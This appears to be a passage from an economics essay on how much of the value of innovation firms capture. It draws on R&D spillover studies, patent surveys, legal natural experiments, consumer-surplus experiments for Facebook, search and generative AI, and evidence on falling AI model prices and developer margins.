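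The balance between helping and hurting other firms also varies by industry and firm size. Bloom and his co-authors found that, of the high-technology sectors they examined, research harmed competitors most in pharmaceuticals, possibly because firms develop "me-too" drugs that resemble existing ones. They found lower social returns for small firms, which tend to work in technical niches where few others can use what they learn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use similar technology and compete for similar customers. The others probably learn a great deal from each company's research and also lose sales because of it, and an average across less similar firms cannot show which effect is larger.

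Competition also seems to encourage research. Lucking and colleagues found that firms spent a slightly larger share of their sales on research when their competitors had done more research. Their coefficient implies an increase of about 0.5% for every 10% more research by competitors, although the paper's text gives 5.4%, ten times too high.

### Patents, secrecy and a head start

Economists have also asked companies directly what stops others from copying them. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated several methods of protection from 1 to 7. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing what percentage of their innovations each method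 had worked for.

| Method | Levin and colleagues: products | Levin and colleagues: processes | Cohen and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents against copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

Managers in both surveys thought being first protected a new product better than a patent did, which fits the arithmetic of a temporary lead. They also rated sales and service above patents, and this supports Teece's emphasis on complementary assets.

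The averages hide large differences between industries. In the earlier survey, drug makers rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, while computer makers rated them 3.4. In the later one, drugs and medical equipment were the only industries where patents protected at least half of product innovations. In semiconductors, they protected about a quarter. A competitor usually cannot sell the same drug without using the patented molecule, but a computer contains many inventions, and engineers can design around most of them.

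Firms often patent inventions even when patents are a poor defence against copying. Cohen and his co-authors found that many did so to block competitors' patents or to protect themselves from lawsuits. In industries such as semiconductors, where a product may use hundreds of patents held by different companies, firms also used their patents to bargain for access to others' technology. A patent can therefore be worth a lot to its owner even if it earns no royalties.

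Managers rated secrecy lowest for protecting products in the earlier survey and nearly highest in the later one. Cohen and his co-authors thought firms really had come to rely on it more, but the two surveys used different questions and samples. Both also relied on the opinions of managers, who may be wrong about what would have happened without a patent. Neither survey covered software companies, whose products are much easier to copy and distribute than a factory process.

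### When the rules changed

Cases in which the law changed give better evidence of how much institutions matter. If institutions determine how much a firm gains from a technical success, changing the rules should change who benefits, even if the technology stays the same.

In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents free of charge. Many came from its research arm, Bell Labs. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) measured other firms' use of this technology by counting how often their new patents cited Bell's. It compared Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age that covered similar technology and had been cited as often before the lawsuit. Over the five years after the settlement, citations of Bell's patents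 rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young, small companies accounted for much of the increase.

The effect was absent in telecommunications equipment. Bell still ran the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, so a competitor with free access to the patents had hardly anyone to sell to. The study did not measure how much profit Bell lost, so it is better evidence that the patents held back other firms than that they made Bell rich.

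The biotechnology company Celera provides a similar test with temporary rights. Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome and sold access to its data under contracts that forbade buyers to pass it on. Its protection for each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, which took at most two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) compared Celera's genes with genes that had always been public, including ones sequenced in the same year. She also compared the same genes before and after they became public, in case Celera's were simply less interesting. She estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by 20 to 30%, and the gap persisted after the rights ended.

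That is a considerable loss from a short period of protection, and Celera does not seem to have gained much in return. In 2002, with a free public version on the way, it switched from selling data to developing drugs. But Williams's result does not apply to every kind of protection. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found no important effect of patents on later research, possibly because a patent publishes the information it protects, while Celera's contracts restricted access to its data.

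Non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor, offer a closer look at how protection affects the firm that has it. Michigan refused to enforce them until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that continued to refuse enforcement. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers relative to those in the other states, and the effect was greater for people with narrow technical specialities.

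*The Value of Employee Retention* (Younge and Marx, 2016) found that the market value of Michigan companies relative to their assets rose by nearly 10% after the state changed its rules, compared with companies in states that had not. The firms had the same technology as before, so this is fairly direct evidence that a legal rule affects how much of that technology's value they keep. However, Michigan's economy depended heavily on cars, and changes in that industry could explain some of the difference, though both studies tried to allow for this.

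More protection for existing firms can also reduce innovation overall. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared American states whose courts or legislatures had changed the rules on enforcing these agreements, which restrict employees from joining competitors, with states where the rules had not changed. A typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over the following ten years. If the same held for AI, stopping researchers from changing employers would help their current employer, but its competitors would learn less from it.

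### Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines

Factors other than rules can also keep profits low. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six older capital-intensive industries. They conclude that in railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation, the companies that built the capacity earned thin margins or went bankrupt, while most of the value went to businesses that used it. They expect AI developers to face the same problem if they only sell access to models, though some of their figures support this argument better than others.

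Narayanan and Kapur cite returns of 15% a year on American railway capital up to 1860 to show how profitable railways were before competition squeezed margins. The number matches an estimate by Albert Fishlow in *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-Bellum Economy* (1965). Narayanan and Kapur say it covers both direct and indirect returns. Indirect returns include benefits to farmers and other customers, so the figure measures the value the railways created, not what their investors earned.

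In *The Union Pacific Railroad* (1960), Robert Fogel estimated that the railway earned an average of 11.6% a year in the 1870s on what it had cost to build, and that the return to society was 29.9%. Union Pacific therefore kept nearly two fifths of the return, far more than the pattern Narayanan and Kapur describe would suggest. It still went bankrupt in 1893 because it had taken on too much debt.

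The telecoms figures come from the collapse around 2000. If fibre-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, it multiplied by 5.7 every year, which is plausible for what the cables could have carried. Paul Starr's *The Great Telecom Implosion* (2002) gives a 500-fold increase between 1998 and 2001, because companies laid five times as much fibre and new equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much. Demand only quadrupled, and most of the fibre went unused. Narayanan and Kapur add that roughly $2 trillion in market value disappeared. That figure measures the fall in share prices from the top of a bubble, so it includes a lot of hoped-for gains as well as money spent on cables.

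Earlier telecoms history suggests the opposite. AT&T, which owned the Bell System, paid its shareholders $9 a share every year from the early 1920s to the late 1950s, including during the Depression. It had a monopoly over most American telephone service, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return.

Narayanan and Kapur give typical net margins of 2 to 4% for airlines and say the industry has destroyed investors' capital for eight decades. The margins are about right for normal years, according to figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, but too high for bad years such as 2020, when airlines lost about $138 billion. The claim about eight decades is too sweeping, since IATA's figures show margins of around 5% in 2015 and 2016, and returns above the cost of capital for a few years from 2015.

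The essay gives no figures for electricity. American regulators generally set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return on shareholders' money, in recent years usually between 9 and 10%. The utility can't charge a hospital the full value of uninterrupted power, but it usually recovers its investment. Keeping only a small share of the value it creates is therefore much less dangerous for a utility than for an airline, which has no regulator setting its prices to cover its costs.

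Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, rather than competition, stopped railway, electricity and telephone companies from keeping more of the value they created. If Kshirsagar is right, these industries are a poor guide to AI developers, whose prices no regulator controls. Railways also had local monopolies and sometimes agreed prices with each other, which gave them some protection that sellers of AI models lack. Narayanan and Kapur take this as a reason to expect AI developers to do worse.

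They also expect investment in AI infrastructure to reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. They calculate that AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, up to a quarter of the world economy, to recover that investment in five years at a net margin of 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but requiring net profit to repay the full investment counts much of the cost twice. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, which already spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over the years in which a company uses them. A 5% margin could still be too low to satisfy investors, but the revenue needed to avoid a loss is much smaller than these figures.

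### Innovators that kept large profits

Examples chosen from industries that needed a lot of capital are likely to make innovation look unprofitable. Narayanan and Kapur themselves describe several exceptions, such as business software companies, which have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. These companies can copy a program for nothing, their customers find it hard to leave, and a program can remain useful for decades. AI models lack at least the last of these advantages, because a better model may replace them within months.

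Two of the six industries in the essay also kept good margins despite enormous capital costs. Cloud computing companies charge customers for moving their data out and give discounts to those that commit to a minimum spend. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a capital-intensive business can stay profitable only if it becomes more like software or few competitors remain.

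Pharmaceutical companies rely on patents to keep some of the value they create. Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor brought in $9.6 billion in 2011. Generic versions entered the American market at the end of November that year, and Pfizer's revenue from the drug fell to $3.9 billion in 2012.

Profits on that scale can pay for a lot of further research, but they don't guarantee its success. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on an intended successor, torcetrapib, when it abandoned the drug in 2006 because more patients had died in the group taking it. Xerox, whose patented copiers brought its revenue above $1 billion by 1968, used some of the money to set up a laboratory in Palo Alto. Researchers there developed the graphical interface, but Apple and Microsoft later earned far more from it than Xerox did. In 1975 Xerox agreed with American antitrust authorities to license its copier patents,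 and Japanese manufacturers later took much of the market.

These examples are no more representative than bankrupt railways, because people remember successful products. A fairer approach is to measure private and social returns for the same set of innovations. Mansfield and colleagues did this for 17 mostly fairly ordinary industrial innovations in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (1977). The median return was 25% a year for the innovator and 56% for society. In about 30% of cases, the innovator's return was so low that no company would have invested had it known the outcome, but society's return was high enough to make the investment worthwhile. The sample is small and depended on firms' willingness to share data, but it includes both profitable and disappointing projects.

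## What experiments show about internet services

Economists can't use prices and sales to estimate what free internet services are worth to their users. Nordhaus's figure of about 2% comes from productivity statistics, which also largely leave out free services. Several groups of economists have instead offered people money to stop using a service and recorded who accepted.

### Offers to give up Facebook

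In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a single offered payment, which varied between $1 and $1,000 from person to person. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, much as the share who buy a product at each price would.

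The economists told participants that they would pick one person in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. If the person had accepted the offer, the economists paid them at the end of the month, after checking that they had stayed off Facebook. Nobody received a second offer, so participants had no reason to refuse a good one in the hope of getting more.

In summer 2016 the median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month. A year later the median was $37.76, but the margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. Individual answers varied widely, and a fifth of users valued the service at less than a dollar a month, according to Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018). People with more Facebook friends wanted more money to leave, while people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, presumably because they had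 alternatives.

For other services, the economists used Google Surveys to ask a much larger sample of American internet users whether they would give up a whole category, such as all search engines, for a year. The 64,940 answers were hypothetical, and nobody was paid.

| Category | Median for a year, 2016 | Median for a year, 2017 | 95% interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
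| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $140 | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114 to $210 |

The dollar amounts are hard to take literally. The eight medians for 2017 add up to about $32,000, roughly what the median American with any income received that year. People also valued social media as a whole less than Facebook alone, for which $37.76 a month comes to $453 a year. The larger sample included people who rarely use social media, which may explain some of the gap, and a hypothetical question about a year differs from a real offer for a month.

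The ranking of services looks more reliable. In a separate test, participants repeatedly picked the best and worst options from lists that mixed services with cuts in salary. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the simple offers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that search and email rank so high because many people need them for work.

In a laboratory experiment in Europe, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook, €59 for maps and nothing for Twitter. The students said they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. WhatsApp carried no advertising at the time, so its owner, Facebook, earned almost nothing from the service these students valued most.

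*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) extended the method well beyond the United States, covering ten services in 13 countries. It estimated that users gained about $2.5 trillion a year, or 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Several of the co-authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### A rough capture rate for Facebook

In 2017 Facebook took in about $84 for each user in the United States and Canada, nearly all of it from advertising. Across the whole company, operating profit and research spending together came to 69% of revenue. If the margin was the same in North America, Facebook kept about $58 per user before development costs. The median user's valuation was $453, so:

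capture rate = 58 / (453 + 58) = 11%

The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. One reason is that a capture rate compares totals, so it needs the average valuation, which a minority of devoted users pulls far above the median. In *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan and colleagues, 2018), participants bid in real auctions for payments to leave Facebook, and the average user wanted more than $1,000 to stay off it for a year. That average would put the capture rate at about 5%.

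People may ask for more money to give up a service than they would pay to keep it. They dislike losing what they already have, and they can ask for more money than they own. They may also refuse on principle to pay for a service that has always been free. For *Valuing Facebook* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked Facebook users both kinds of question. The median user would pay $1 a month to keep Facebook, while the median user in another group wanted $59 a month to give it up.

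The compensation people would accept to give up a service is the usual measure of how much worse off they would be without it. But consumer surplus depends on what they would pay, which also limits what Facebook could ever have charged. If users would pay only a fifth of what they would accept, their gain falls to $91 a year and Facebook's capture rate rises to 39%.

The calculation also leaves out the gains to advertisers, who are Facebook's customers. An advertiser that pays $1 for a click and makes $1.50 from it gains 50 cents. Counting such gains as value created would lower the capture rate, from 11% to just under 10% if advertisers gained $84 per user on top of what they paid. However, some of an advertiser's gain, like some of the returns to research, is business taken from a competitor and creates no new value. Ads could also make Facebook less valuable to users, but this effect seems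 small. Facebook shows no ads to a random group of users, and their median valuation of the service does not differ significantly from that of other users.

The estimated share of value that Google keeps from search depends on whether people imagine losing all search engines or only Google. Google's revenue from the United States in 2017 was about $52 billion, or roughly $210 per adult. Even if all of it had come from search, it would be only about 1% of the $17,530 that the median person wanted for giving up search engines. This fits Boing Boing's headline claim that Facebook keeps a larger share of its value than search or email. But if only Google closed, people would use Bing. Google's own contribution is the difference in value between the two, which is far less than $17,530, so Google may capture a large part of what it adds.

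An older estimate for eBay avoids the compensation problem because it uses what people were prepared to bid. *How much is social media worth?* cites research by Bapna, Jank and Shmueli, who found that the median buyer gained $4 per transaction in 2003 and that buyers gained $7 billion in total. eBay's revenue that year was about $2.2 billion and its net profit was $442 million. Leaving aside what sellers gained, eBay's capture rate before development costs was therefore between 6% and 24%.

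### When users would rather everyone left

These estimates assume that people know what a service does for them. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this assumption by paying people to deactivate Facebook and then seeing how they felt. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money each would want to stay off the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the average was $180. Among the 61% who would accept less than $102, the economists randomly assigned some to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group.

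Participants who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly watching television and partly with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported slightly greater well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, and the payment they wanted for staying away longer had fallen by at most a little over a tenth.

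Taken at face value, an average of $180 for four weeks is $2,340 a year. Facebook earned about $71 per North American user before development costs in 2018, so its capture rate would be only 3%. But people who wanted a lot of money to leave Facebook were a little happier without it. Some of them may have used it out of habit and misjudged what they would miss. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

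If people overestimate what a service is worth to them, it creates less value than the surveys suggest and the firm keeps a larger share. But the deactivation experiment implies only a modest adjustment, since cutting the $453 valuation by an eighth raises Facebook's capture rate from 11% to about 13%. People also want things besides greater well-being. Someone may value news and contact with distant relatives even if following them is sometimes unpleasant.

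A harder problem is that one person's use of a platform can make life worse for people who don't use it. A student may join TikTok mainly to avoid missing out, because everyone else is on it. If researchers offer to pay that student to quit while everyone else stays, the amount the student asks for includes compensation for being left out, a harm the platform itself created.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this with US college students. They first asked how much a student would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how the student would value a deactivation that included most other students at the same university. Real payments again depended on the answers.

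In the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, the average user wanted $59 to quit TikTok while other users stayed, and $47 to quit Instagram on the same terms. But users would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to quit TikTok, and $10 for everyone to quit Instagram. The published version concludes that both platforms benefit users on the standard measure but harm them once effects on non-users are included.

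Suppose a platform earns $5 of profit per user over four weeks. If each user gains $59, the platform captures 8% of the combined value. If each user's gain is really $20, it captures 20%. If each user loses $28, the combined value is minus $23 and a capture rate no longer makes sense, though the firm still has $5 per user to spend on its next project.

The students were asked about platforms that their friends use to follow each other, so the result probably doesn't carry over to search or maps, since hardly anyone feels left out because a neighbour uses a search engine. The result may matter for WhatsApp in a different way, because the €536 that students wanted to leave on their own includes compensation for losing touch with everyone who stayed. If they and all their contacts moved to another messaging app together, most of that loss would disappear.

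### Large profits from a small share

Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of $83 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion and an operating profit of $129 billion. These profits are what remained after each company spent around $60 billion on research, along with its other operating costs.

Scale explains much of this. About 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and its operating profit is roughly $2 per person a month. With that many users, a company whose service is worth $20 a month to each of them can leave them most of that value and still make an enormous total profit. An additional user also costs Meta very little, unlike an additional user of an AI model.

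Advertising also lets these companies collect money from people who gain a lot and charge nothing to those who gain little. When someone types "divorce lawyer" into Google, an automatic auction ranks law firms by how much each will pay for a click and how likely people are to click on its ad. The winner pays roughly the least that would keep its position. If a click is worth $30 to one firm and $27 to a competitor whose ad is equally likely to be clicked, the winner pays about $27, so Google receives about nine tenths of what the click is worth to the winner. Google may earn nothing from a search for the height of a mountain.

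Google can keep a tiny share of what search is worth to its users and a large share of what the advertisements are worth to advertisers. A seller of plain AI access has trouble charging different customers different prices. Google's auction solves this problem because advertisers, such as law firms, reveal what a customer is worth to them when they bid. Meta's auctions work similarly but choose advertisements based on what Meta knows about the person.

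Meta's revenue per Facebook user in the United States and Canada rose from $84 in 2017 to about $227 in 2023, the last year for which it published the figure by region. If users had valued Facebook as much in 2023 as in 2017, the capture rate from the earlier calculation would have more than doubled, to about 24%. Some of the increase in revenue per user came from Instagram, because Meta counted Instagram's revenue but not people who used only Instagram.

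Network effects protect these profits, since advertisers follow users. But TikTok attracted an enormous audience by recommending videos from strangers, so people could use it before their friends joined. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time.

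Google's advantage depends more on distribution. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google handled 89% of American searches in 2020, and that about half of all searches were made where a contract made Google the default, such as in the Safari browser on an iPhone. Google paid $26.3 billion for these positions in 2021. Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from Safari searches, so it took a considerable part of the value as the owner of the complementary asset.

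The court also found that Google could charge more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow. Google had concluded from its own research in 2020 that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue. If so, Google doesn't owe all of its profit to having a better product.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on why people stay with Google. When the economists made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it afterwards. Many users had apparently underestimated Bing because they had never tried it. Others stayed with whichever search engine was the default, even after the economists changed it to Bing.

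In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default positions. Both sides appealed.

Wikipedia brings in little money compared with the value people get from it. *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?* (Brynjolfsson and Collis, 2019) reported that the median American valued it at about $150 a year, and converted this into $42 billion of consumer surplus for the whole country. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had revenue of about $120 million worldwide that year, mostly from donations. Even if all of that had come from Americans, it would have been about 0.3% of the surplus.

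Wikipedia could probably earn billions of dollars from advertising, but the Wikimedia Foundation and the volunteers who write the articles have decided against it. Its licence also lets anyone copy the articles, so if Wikipedia did run advertisements, a competitor could offer the same text without them. Google often shows a summary from Wikipedia beside its search results, and AI developers train their models on the articles. The foundation now sells large companies faster and more convenient access to the text, but this brings in only a small part of its income.

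Alphabet made capital investments of $91 billion in 2025 and Meta $72 billion, largely in data centres and chips for AI. Advertising profits paid for much of this, and they let both companies keep developing AI models that have not yet earned back their cost.

### What Americans would want for giving up AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson have applied the same method to AI assistants. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together had about $7 billion in American revenue from it. If consumer surplus and revenue made up all the value, users would have received 93% of it.

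Slides by Collis show how they arrived at the total. They multiplied 82.3 million American users by an average valuation of $98 a month and by twelve. The average comes from asking people whether they would give up AI tools for a month in return for various amounts:

| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
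| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

About half of the users would have given up AI for around $3. The average is much higher because a minority refused even large offers. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area under them gives the same $98, and half of that area lies between $150 and $400. The $97 billion estimate therefore depends heavily on how a fairly small group of people answered questions about large sums.

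Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the survey with about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. The average valuation rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the median from about $3.40 to $11.50. The higher average and an increase in users from 99 million to 115 million raised the estimated surplus from $116 billion a year to $172 billion. The 2024 estimate of $97 billion also used an average of $98, so the rise to $116 billion in July 2025 came entirely from a larger number of users.

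Unlike participants in the Facebook experiment, people in these surveys received no money, so they may have answered carelessly or exaggerated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to be similar in each survey, which would make the increase more reliable than the level. The level could also be too low, because 12% of users refused the highest offer, $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that. Extending the offers to $1,000 could add up to $60 to the monthly average. The curve the economists fitted to the answers falls so slowly that the average would be infinite without an upper limit.

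Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a further rise to $183 billion in July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users. The average amount people would want for giving up the models fell slightly, even though the models had improved over those four months. New users may be less enthusiastic than early ones, or the fall may be due to chance.

The 2026 paper compares the $172 billion of American surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, which would put the developers' share at about 8% at most. That comparison has become less certain. The revenue figure comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025, and by March 2026 OpenAI alone was taking in about $2 billion a month from consumers and businesses together. Developers also keep less than revenue suggests, because they pay for the computing that free users consume.

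As with search, the question was about giving up every AI tool, so the survey can't show what any one developer could charge. Someone who wants $100 to go without AI for a month might switch from one assistant to another for $5. Respondents used 2.6 different products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they wanted for giving up AI. A quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, in some cases through an employer. The others may also value AI at more than $20 a month but find the free version good enough.

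These surveys are weakest on business use. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and they wanted more money to give it up than the other respondents did. But employees answer for themselves. If an AI assistant helps an accountant finish a tax return in two hours instead of five, the accountant may value the easier afternoon, the employer may value three more hours of work, and clients may eventually pay lower fees. The accountant's answer is likely to reflect only the easier afternoon.

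As with TikTok, people's answers may also reflect the disadvantage of going without AI while others use it. An accountant whose colleagues all work faster with AI might want a great deal of money to be the only one without it, even if the firm gained little from AI. None of the surveys asked how much money people would want if everyone at their workplace gave it up.

Some business use involves no person who could answer the question. A company may have software that sends thousands of invoices a day to an AI model, or agents that test code overnight. To measure what that is worth, economists would need to compare the company's costs and output with and without the model. They would also need to find out how much of the saving the company passed on to its customers.

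## What AI developers charge, earn and spend

When software rather than a person uses an AI model, there is no user to ask what the model is worth, but the company running the software still gets a bill. The bill depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for them. Both have changed so much since 2023 that estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from about 40% to 99.9% a year.

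### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) gives the largest estimate of how fast prices have fallen. It tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test at each date. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. For a fixed score in science, mathematics or programming, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Counting tokens matters because recent "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. For example, an answer that takes an older model 1,000 tokens at $10 per million would cost one cent, while one that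 takes a reasoning model 10,000 tokens at $5 per million would cost five cents. The study also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included nearly ten times as many models per test.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price of a given capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year across the whole market. Zhu used 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from test scores. Models already on sale hardly got cheaper. Nearly all of the decline came from developers releasing better models at about the same price as the old ones.

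| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | From April 2023 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | List price per token across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (40%) |
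| Zhu, same models over time | List price per token of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.1 times (7%) |

These numbers apply to different customers. Someone who needs only what the best model could do in 2023 has saved an enormous amount by switching each time to the cheapest model that can do it. Customers who always buy the newest model pay roughly the same per token as before and get better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, so these customers' total bills may have grown. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models, so it falls more slowly than the lowest price for a fixed level of performance.

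The evidence on cost per completed task is thinner. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated that this cost had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any decline after adjusting for capability, but had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. These measurements also covered only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's study that were cheapest for their performance, so Zhu doesn't claim to have refuted their estimate.

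Zhu's estimate of a 40% annual price decline is also uncertain, with a statistical range of about 10% to 59%. The result depends on which tests go into the capability scale. Leaving out six tests that Zhu flagged because their questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated price decline much slower under two of the three methods. List prices also exclude discounts for large customers, so the prices companies actually paid may have fallen faster.

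Half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. There was no clear decline from January to July 2026.

Shrinking developer margins seem to explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. Prices of closed models fell only a little faster. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a threefold yearly fall to better methods.

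*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and it gives competition a bigger role in the decline. It finds a break in the trend in May 2024 and interprets this as the point where competition took over from technology in driving prices down. The break shows when the trend changed but doesn't establish why. The two explanations are compatible, because better methods lower the cost of an answer and competition forces developers to pass the saving on.

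### What a price cut does to revenue

A price cut reduces a developer's revenue unless customers buy enough more to make up for it. Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, revenue stays the same.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above one. The estimate is based on usage on Microsoft's cloud service Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. The paper also found that prices differed widely between models of similar capability, with open models about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones.

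An elasticity just above one gives a developer little reason to cut prices. Suppose a developer has $100 of revenue, spends $15 serving customers, and cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.1, use rises by 12% and revenue by 1%. Serving costs also rise by 12%, so the developer has about $84 left instead of $85.

*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's data, reports a far weaker response to price: a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This figure comes from comparing different models rather than the same model at different prices. Better models usually cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price. The comparison still shows that low prices alone don't attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4, at about $1.94 per million tokens, was used slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.15, while a small model from the Chinese developer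 Qwen cost $0.05 and was used very little.

Customers may also respond more strongly to price cuts over several years, as they redesign their software around cheaper AI. Fradkin raised this possibility in his own earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), and added that a developer short of computing power can't serve all the customers a price cut would bring. Some of those customers would come from rivals, and would stay with them if the rivals matched the cut.

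Most of the 2026 price cuts came after the months Zhu studied. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced prices over the summer. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says completes a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1, which it says cut the cost of typical work by about 25%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did this "while preserving our margins" by combining lower prices with better efficiency. In November 2025, Anthropic had cut the list price itself by two thirds, from $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $25 for Opus 4.5.

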